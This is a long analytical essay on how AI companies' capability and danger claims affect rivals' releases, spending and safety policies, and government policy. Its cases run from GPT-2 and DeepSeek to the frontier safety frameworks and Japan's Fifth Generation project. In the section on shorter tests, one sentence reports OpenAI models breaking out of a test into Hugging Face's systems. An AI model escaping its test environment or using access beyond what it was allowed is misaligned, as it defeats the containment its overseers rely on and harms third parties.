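Withholding a model is a poor signal of how capable it is. A costly signal is credible only if it costs less for a company that has the capability than for one that doesn't, but a company with a strong model loses more sales by withholding it than a company with a weak one. Withholding can therefore show that a company is cautious only if outsiders already have another reason to think the model is powerful.

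Anthropic also offered evidence about Mythos that outsiders could check. It described flaws that the model had found in widely used software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and programmers could inspect and fix them. Outside organisations, including the British government's testers, could use the model themselves. In 2019, OpenAI's samples and smaller model showed fairly well what GPT-2 could write, but samples could not establish the claim that it was dangerous, because that claim was a forecast of what people would do with it.

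Anthropic soon offered this level of capability to the public. By June it was selling Claude Fable 5, which LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* calls the first publicly available model of the Mythos class. By November its range included Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz describes as the company's most capable public model for cybersecurity. These releases don't show that the April warning was false, because Anthropic and the defenders had used the time to add safeguards and repair software. OpenAI was by then making similar arguments, and spent weeks before releasing Astra explaining why the model's hacking ability called for stronger safeguards.

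Many people concluded from GPT-2 that a company that calls its model too dangerous is advertising. Anyone who assumed the same about Mythos without looking at the evidence would have underestimated the model. Claims of danger still need checking. Panter argues that some warnings about military AI are exaggerated because they rest on tests of unmodified models under unrealistic conditions. In one set of simulated crises, telling the models to be cautious made them noticeably less likely to escalate.

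Many developers say nothing about the models they don't release. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec says that China has models that are not public, so its real distance from the United States may be "smaller or larger" than comparisons suggest. Outsiders tend to remember only that the gap may be smaller.

### Two claims about Erdős problems

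The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, tracks on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to search for papers related to these problems. Mark Sellke, one of the researchers, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that the site "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

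The error was treating the two phrases as equivalent. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. He called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it embarrassing. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). The Decoder criticised Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had done.

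This claim was corrected in days, whereas the missile gap claim took four years to correct. Anyone could read the papers, and the person best placed to judge the claim saw it almost at once. Bloom also pointed out that what the tool had really done was still impressive, because finding forgotten solutions in a scattered literature is useful to mathematicians.

Seven months later OpenAI made a much bolder claim. The unit distance problem, posed by Erdős in 1946, is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only very slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased, general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. The model had found a way to place points so that, for some fixed δ above zero, at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs are one unit apart for infinitely many values of *n*.

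This time OpenAI had the proof checked before announcing it. Two OpenAI mathematicians, one of them Sellke, asked Daniel Litt, an outside expert, to look for errors. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified version of the argument with comments from nine mathematicians. One of the nine, Bloom, who had refuted the October claim, called the result "both surprising and impressive". Another, W. T. Gowers, wrote that if a person had submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended it without hesitation. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version, checked with the proof-checking program Lean, that assumes only two older theorems.

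A true claim can become exaggerated as it passes from one person to another. When Gowers heard about the result from Bubeck on a video call, he thought the model had *proved* the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his view of the world and wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning, he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things.

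The experts were careful about what the result showed. Bloom writes that to find the construction, a person would have needed time to spend on the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in an unpromising approach and knowledge of a distant branch of number theory. The model combined all of these with great patience. Bubeck, whose wording had caused trouble in October, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". OpenAI had also tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and a rival cannot tell from one success how often it succeeds.

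After the October mistake, Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". She was right that the claim was misleading, as she had been about Google's video. But a company with excellent unreleased models can publish a careless post as easily as one with poor models, so readers could learn something from the post about OpenAI's checking but almost nothing about its research. A competitor that had concluded from the post that OpenAI was falling behind would have had to change its mind in May.

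## How one company's claims change its rivals' spending, releases and safety work

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on one of its language models. The New York Times reported that within three weeks managers at Google had declared a "code red" and moved staff from other work to build competing products. This is one of the best-documented cases of an AI company reacting to a rival, because employees described that winter's meetings and documents to reporters.

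Outsiders seldom learn why a company changed its plans. Internal documents and court testimony are the best evidence, though someone who writes an alarming memo may want a bigger budget. Executives' public explanations are weaker evidence because executives also want to please investors. If we know only that one company acted soon after another, the two events may be unconnected.

### Google and ChatGPT

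Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but had mostly kept it from the public. At a staff meeting in December 2022, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, said the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because its reputation was at stake, CNBC reported. Google learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted a chatbot and how readily they forgave its mistakes.

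In January 2023 the Times described an internal slide presentation about Google's response. The company planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year. It would create a "green lane" to push the employees who checked whether technology was fair and ethical to approve it faster, and would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in a release. The slides are strong evidence that a rival's product loosened safety reviews, because Google wrote the plan down before it launched anything. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said he had not issued a code red himself, but the slides are more important evidence than whether he did.

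Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In Google's promotional material, Bard gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that one employee had called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the responsible-AI team, had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

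Microsoft wanted Google to react, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Google earned most of the profits from web search and Microsoft very little, so an expensive contest over search would hurt Google more. This gave Microsoft a reason to provoke Google, whereas in the simple race models a laggard gains nothing by provoking the leader.

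ChatGPT also led Anthropic to release a model it had been holding back. Anthropic had trained the first Claude by the spring of 2022 and used it only for research. In a March 2023 statement of its views, the company said that it had not wanted to speed up AI progress, and that it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is the company's own account, but it fits the fact that Anthropic gave up several months of sales and publicity while it had a model that few others could match.

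### What executives told their own colleagues

In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent an email about OpenAI to Bill Gates and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's researchers while they competed at game-playing stunts, and that this had been a mistake. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily reproduce. After looking into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models, he was "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer to explain why he wanted to go ahead, and the next month Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

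Here a private document connects an estimate of a rival's capability to a particular sum of money. Scott was arguing for the investment, so he had a reason to make the gap sound large. But he also admitted that he had underestimated his rivals and dismissed real advances, partly because the rivals had chosen to demonstrate them with games.

OpenAI had its own code red in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to postpone work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, said the model had been in preparation for months and that the code red was not why it came out that week. That is plausible, since a leading model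 takes longer than ten days to train. The memo is good evidence that Gemini 3 changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but the release date alone is weak evidence of any effect.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In both episodes, the rival had a real product that anyone could try. The reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 also began with a real product, but people associated it with a misleading number.

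The number came from a technical report that DeepSeek had published a month earlier on V3, the general-purpose model from which it made R1, its reasoning model. The main training run for V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out its earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the cost of owning the chips. The run used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $60 million to buy at an assumed $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, made a rough estimate that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in all.

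DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. Within a week its app topped Apple's American download chart, and people were repeating the V3 figure as the price of matching OpenAI. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing about $593 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. Gul puts the total loss in American technology stocks at $1 trillion. The cost figure had already been public for a month and the model for a week, so the main news that weekend was how much attention they were getting.

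A fair comparison would have set DeepSeek's training run against a similar run at an American company. Dario Amodei wrote that week that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a year earlier, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. On that trend, a $30 million model would cost $7.5 million a year later. DeepSeek was therefore slightly ahead of the trend, but it had not done for $6 million what cost its rivals billions. Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, since he was a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but anyone could check the arithmetic against DeepSeek's own report. In September 2025, DeepSeek added in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost only another $294,000.

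DeepSeek's claim was accurate, and the exaggeration came from people who treated part of the cost as the whole. A company that wants to avoid starting a panic may need to do more than state in its technical report what a cost figure leaves out.

### What DeepSeek's rivals did

Altman called R1 impressive on the day of the crash and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in a couple of weeks, so DeepSeek did not speed up that release, though it may have sped up other work at OpenAI.

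OpenAI's attitude to openness seems to have changed more. On 31 January Altman wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed. A week later it began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as R1 already showed its own in full. In August 2025 it released two language models that anyone could download, its first of that kind since GPT-2. Altman's remark is better evidence than most public statements because it conceded a point to critics.

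Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, made a similar concession. He had argued for years that closed models were better, but in February 2025 Baidu announced that its next major model would be open. Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much openness helps a model to spread. Alibaba released a new model on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday. Reporters took the date as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek, which may be right, but they had no other evidence.

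The Information reported that managers at Meta set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built its model so cheaply and what Meta could copy. This is a healthy response to a surprising claim. The engineers could read DeepSeek's report, download the model and test the methods themselves, which nobody could have done with a secret system.

The large American companies did not cut their budgets, although investors had expected cheaper training to mean that they would need fewer chips. The table shows their capital spending in billions of dollars. Most of it is for data centres and the equipment in them, but Amazon's figures also include warehouses.

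| Company | Spent in 2023 | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025, announced early that year | Plan for 2025 by October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 75 | 91–93 |
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | about 100 | about 125 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 60–65 | 70–72 |

The spending plans in the fourth column are not good evidence of a reaction to DeepSeek. Meta announced its plan three days before the crash and only four days after DeepSeek's release, too soon to have drawn up a $60 billion budget in response. Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs in early February, and both planned slower growth than in the previous year. Alphabet planned an increase of about 40 percent, down from 60, and Amazon about 20 percent, down from nearly 60. The sharper increases came later in the year.

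### Rivalry or demand?

When Alphabet raised its spending plan in July 2025, it cited growing demand from cloud customers. By the end of September, those customers had signed contracts for about $155 billion of future services. Microsoft repeatedly said that it had more customers for computing power than it could serve. A company in that position has a reason to build more capacity even if it ignores its competitors.

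But some of those customers are competitors in the AI race. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion in contracted future revenue and said that about 45 percent of it, or roughly $280 billion, came from OpenAI. OpenAI needs the computing power partly to stay ahead of Google and Anthropic. Part of the demand Microsoft records therefore comes from the AI race itself, and nobody outside these companies can say how large that part is.

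Pichai said in July 2024 that for Google the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said much the same. Companies that would rather overbuild than fall behind ought to be sensitive to alarming news about a rival. But both men were saying this before DeepSeek became famous, and neither was responding to a particular claim.

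Nadella's explanation shows how hard it is to tell what the DeepSeek news changed. As the panic began, he invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. If AI had turned out to be more expensive than expected, Microsoft could still have justified higher spending by saying that it had to keep up.

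The evidence for an effect on products is fairly good. Rivals' releases changed what Google and OpenAI worked on within weeks, according to the two companies' own documents. For capital spending, the best evidence is Scott's email, which concerns a single investment in 2019. The growth in spending since then has too many other causes for anyone to attribute much of it to rivals' claims, true or false.

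### What safety policies say about competitors

Leading developers publish policies on which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Three of these policies make some safeguards or delays depend on what competitors do, so what a company believes about its rivals can directly affect its precautions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the most explicit clause, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area of dangerous capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a system with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more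 protective than the other developer's.

The summary mentions only a rival that "releases" such a system, but the clause also covers one that develops it without releasing it. OpenAI can test a released model, but it would have to rely on leaks, intelligence or the rival's own claims to learn about an unreleased one. The quoted text doesn't define rigorous confirmation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own staff, makes that judgement, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

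This wording was still published in the autumn of 2026, but it may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the framework's most serious thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing framework to GPT-6 Astra, rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, and said this rating called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, makes no exception for what rivals do in its rules on accepting risk. Under those rules, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until it has added enough safeguards.

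Under the 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when Google decides whether a model that could help people do serious harm is safe enough to release, it may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well protected they are. If they are similarly capable and have few protections, the extra risk from Google's release "is likely low". Google's own governance bodies make this judgement, and their evidence is comparatively good because Google can test the other models. But unlike OpenAI's clause, this passage does not require the company to stay stricter than its rivals or to announce that it has relied on the comparison. In principle, each careless release could help justify the next.

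Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, and would then acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The new version did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

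The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Under the policy, Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that have doubled the pace of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it comes to believe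 that it has lost its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their precautions.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals' conduct can affect | Whether OpenAI may lower its safeguards | How much extra risk a release seems to add | Whether Anthropic has promised to delay |
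| Evidence required | Rigorous confirmation that a rival lacks comparable safeguards | Capabilities and protections of public models | Clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that all close rivals are careful |
| If the evidence is unclear | Safeguards stay | Google uses its judgement | Neither promise applies |
| Who judges | Safety Advisory Group and leadership | Internal governance bodies | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and a trust |

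The third row shows how ambiguity affects these policies differently. Under OpenAI's clause, a rival's vague boast should change nothing, because OpenAI has to confirm the facts before it relaxes its requirements. Under Anthropic's policy, the same boast could be enough to remove the first promise, since there would no longer be clear evidence that no rival is close. Silence could have the same effect. Suppose Anthropic has eight serious competitors and is 95 percent sure about each, independently, that it is not close. Anthropic is then only 66 percent sure that none of them is close, which falls short of clear evidence.

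Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals are doing the same, it must publish what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, must also approve the decision. These rules make it harder to use a rival as an excuse, but the evidence about the rival would still come mainly from Anthropic.

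The policy also says that Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that it is better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, although it will not necessarily delay a release to do so. A credible claim about safety can therefore put pressure on rivals too. The companies' safety frameworks are an example. OpenAI's governance document acknowledges that its approach draws on an idea for such policies that METR, an evaluation group, first proposed, and Google's cites the policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

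### Shorter tests

Companies can also weaken their precautions without using any clause, by allowing less time for testing. The clearest reports concern OpenAI.

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a talking model it demonstrated live on stage. The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that managers had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. One person told the Post that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to get ahead of it. The date of the conference was therefore enough to hurry OpenAI, without any claim from Google.

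The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess new models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a full-sized reasoning model. The people interviewed blamed competition. One who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new framework, with its clause about competitors, appeared shortly after these reports.

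OpenAI defended the shorter testing by saying that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That could be true, and if software can run in an afternoon the tests that once took a team a month, saving that time doesn't reduce safety. But automation helps most with dangers that testers already know to look for. A week of automated tests is likely to miss problems that surface only after people have experimented with a model for two months.

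Most of this testimony is anonymous, and it comes from people who were unhappy with their employer. It is still better evidence than timing alone, because several people with direct knowledge gave the same reason. It shows that competition shortens tests, but OpenAI's competitors had real products, and none of these people said that OpenAI had hurried because of a claim that turned out to be false.

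The record from 2026 is more mixed. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned run of this type on hold, Axios reported. Much of the research connected with Astra also stopped until it could meet a tougher security standard. A simple account of racing would not predict these decisions, which came while Anthropic was selling a strong rival model. Because competitors could take advantage of the delay, the pause is better evidence of caution than a statement would have been.

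*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), published in August, relays a Financial Times story that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Even if the story is right, it does not show that OpenAI disbanded the team because of a competitor.

### Calls to slow down

In 2026 several heads of AI companies used claims about their technology to argue for going slower. At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured slowing down if everyone else did. In September Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sums up the plan in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of development together. The United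 States would also seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. OpenAI stated its support in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which called for joint action by the leading laboratories and for government measures that change their incentives and help them monitor one another. It promised concrete proposals "soon".

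Warnings that AI is becoming too powerful to build at full speed may serve the companies that issue them. A company that gives such a warning is also telling customers and investors that its own AI is very powerful. Any resulting rules may be easier for a rich company to meet than for a new one, and a slowdown would preserve the leaders' current ranking. Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

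Chinese commentators saw a national version of the same motive. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article for the state-owned Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua argued that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. "No company will actually slow down," Ma said. The newspaper has an interest in this reading, but Amodei's plan gave it some support. He wanted the United States to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to act against Chinese laboratories that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Both measures would slow Anthropic's competitors and do Anthropic little harm. A Chinese company may see an appeal for joint restraint that comes with such measures as another way of trying to win the race.

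There is also a precedent for doubting the signatories. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and a pause would have given it time to catch up.

However, a company that continues at full speed may still sincerely support a slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company can prefer that everyone slows down and still lose by slowing down alone. Such a company would sign the letter and keep building. A company that only wanted publicity would do the same, so we can't distinguish the two by what they do before an agreement exists.

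Acts that require the company to give something up are more informative. In the November essay, Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still defends Anthropic's position near the front, arguing that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. His main evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This is plausible, but he names no company that changed its behaviour as a result, and the argument supports what Anthropic wants to do anyway.

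Anthropic has since given up something more valuable by stopping the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (30 November 2026). This partly contradicts Ma's prediction, since Anthropic will lose sales to any competitor that keeps releasing. But the pause applies only to releases, and a company that holds back its models can still use them to build better ones. The essay still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the speed of research in January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Until outsiders can monitor a framework of that kind, OpenAI and Google will be able to see whether Anthropic has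 stopped releasing new models, but they will have to guess how fast it is developing them.

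## How capability claims move governments

Engineers at Google or Meta can test a rival's released model for themselves within hours. Ministers and legislators usually rely on others to tell them what a foreign model means, many of whom want something from the government. An early case in AI dates from the 1980s, when the rival was Japan.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign computer scientists to Tokyo to hear its plans for a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason as well as calculate. Work began in 1982 at a new institute, with researchers on loan from Japanese electronics companies. They planned to link many processors together and program them in formal logic, so that the machine would draw conclusions from stored facts and rules. Existing computers performed 10,000 to 100,000 logical inferences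 per second, and the target was 100 million to 1 billion. The early plans also described computers that understood speech, and a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy.

In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a popular book warning Americans that Japan could take over the computer industry. They wanted a national laboratory in response. Feigenbaum stood to gain if the government listened, because he had helped invent expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists, and had co-founded companies that sold them. But the fear was reasonable, since Japanese firms were already taking the memory chip market from American ones.

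The United States and Britain both set up programmes whose advocates pointed to Japan.

| Programme | Period | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–92 | about $400 million |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States | 1983–93 | about $1 billion |
| Alvey Programme, Britain | five years from 1983 | £200 million, plus £150 million from industry |

The American programme cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project it was meant to counter. In 1984 Congress also reduced the damages that companies could owe under antitrust law for doing research together, partly so that American computer firms could pool their efforts as Japanese firms did.

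By 1992 the Japanese institute had built parallel machines that reached the lower end of the speed target. Hardly anyone wanted one, because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap. The more ambitious goals for speech and translation were still far off. The ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

Japan's project probably did not cause all of the American spending. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran Strategic Computing, had its own reasons for wanting more computing research, and the Japanese plan gave it an argument that Congress would listen to. The money paid for useful advances in parallel computing and chip design, but DARPA, like Japan, did not get thinking machines. In 1987 a new head of its computing office, unimpressed by the results, cut AI funding sharply, which was much easier than stopping the missile programmes of the 1950s.

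With the Fifth Generation project, Japan announced what it hoped to do within ten years, and many foreigners treated the announcement as a forecast. Americans have read China's 2017 AI plan in a similar way, though a government can publish a target without knowing how to reach it. The plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that this goal comes up in practically every congressional briefing on China's AI. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to the same plan.

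### DeepSeek in Washington and Beijing

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, anyone could download the model, so politicians were reacting to more than a plan. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". President Trump called it a "wake-up call", as Brown notes in *China’s DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. Xinhua exaggerated, because R1 was a strong model but only roughly matched one that OpenAI had already released.

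In February DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met President Xi Jinping. Nine months later, *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) reported that Liang had not appeared in public since. In an April report, a US House committee on China asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. The same month, the US government began requiring licences to sell China the H20, an Nvidia chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. By July it had agreed to let sales resume. Officials had discussed restricting the H20 before DeepSeek released R1, so it is hard to say how much DeepSeek contributed to the decision. The reversal probably owed more to trade talks than to any new estimate of Chinese AI.

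Beliefs about who is ahead can also affect Chinese policy, though not always in the same way as American policy. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Beijing has alternated between control and growth, depending on how it rates its own technology and economy. China's 2023 rules for generative AI, drafted a few months after ChatGPT came out, fit this pattern. The draft made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data, while the final version, three months later, required only effective measures to improve it and exempted systems that the public could not use. If this pattern holds, a success like R1 could make Beijing confident enough to regulate more strictly, although a weak economy would push the other way.

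### One chip, four stories

"AI is Discursive, AI is Material", a 2026 study by Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder, examines how officials and the public talked about DeepSeek. Liu and Widder (2026) summarise it in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. They compared four bodies of text from the months after R1's release: US government documents, articles on Xinhua's website, and posts on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They looked at three themes, each tied to a physical thing: sovereignty to the chip, scale to the data centre, and openness to the file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

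DeepSeek had trained its model on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made with reduced specifications for sale in China under American export controls. The four groups interpreted the use of this chip very differently.

| Source | Main way of describing the chip |
|---|---|
| US government | A chokepoint that leaks |
| Xinhua's website | A blockade that failed |
| Reddit | Nvidia's share price |
| Zhihu | Continued dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software |

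Officials in Washington cited a Chinese company's success with a weakened chip as a reason for tighter controls, while officials in Beijing cited it as proof that controls could not hold China back and only pushed its companies to innovate.

These arguments are not equally good. DeepSeek's success with the H800 does not show that stricter controls would fail, because Nvidia could legally sell that chip to China until the United States banned such sales in October 2023. Liang had said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Engineers on Zhihu, who had less at stake than either government, cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

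Liu and Widder report that neither government gave up on scale, even though R1 needed much less computing power than people assumed its American rivals were using. That efficiency might have weakened the case for enormous data centres, but American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made energy supply and faster construction more important.

Liu and Widder conclude that claims about an AI race help create it as well as describe it. People use the claims to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then cite these measures as proof that there is a race, and the cycle repeats.

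Their comparison shows convincingly that people fitted one event into stories they already believed, but not that the stories caused the spending. All the texts date from after R1 came out, so we can't tell from them whether the model changed anyone's argument or officials kept saying what they had said before. To show that a particular budget was approved because of race talk, a researcher would have to find out who proposed it, what reasons they gave in private, and whether it would have passed without the talk. Timing already rules out some spending as a response to the panic over R1. Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January 2025, the day after R1 came out and well before the panic.

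The finding about scale also counts against a strong version of their claim. If officials want more data centres whether Chinese AI is expensive or cheap, then news about China isn't changing their minds. They can use it to argue for funding, much as DARPA's managers used the Fifth Generation.

### Looking for an effect

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* comes closer to testing cause and effect, though it covers the whole US-China relationship, not only AI. The study uses a language model to classify statements from both countries and checks which kinds come first. It finds that Washington's language became lastingly hostile in March 2018 and Beijing's in May 2019. Confrontational American statements predicted a harder Chinese line, while China's statements about its own strength did not.

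The order of events suggests that Beijing was reacting to what Washington said, but governments usually act as well as talk. Trump announced tariffs on Chinese goods in March 2018. In May 2019 he raised them, and his administration put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist. Beijing may have been reacting to those measures rather than to the words that came with them.

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who hears an alarming claim. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reported one on autonomous weapons in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Americans who read that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons became significantly more willing to have the United States develop them. This is evidence that claims about a rival raise support for arming, though the study covered only one kind of weapon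 and measured only answers to a questionnaire.

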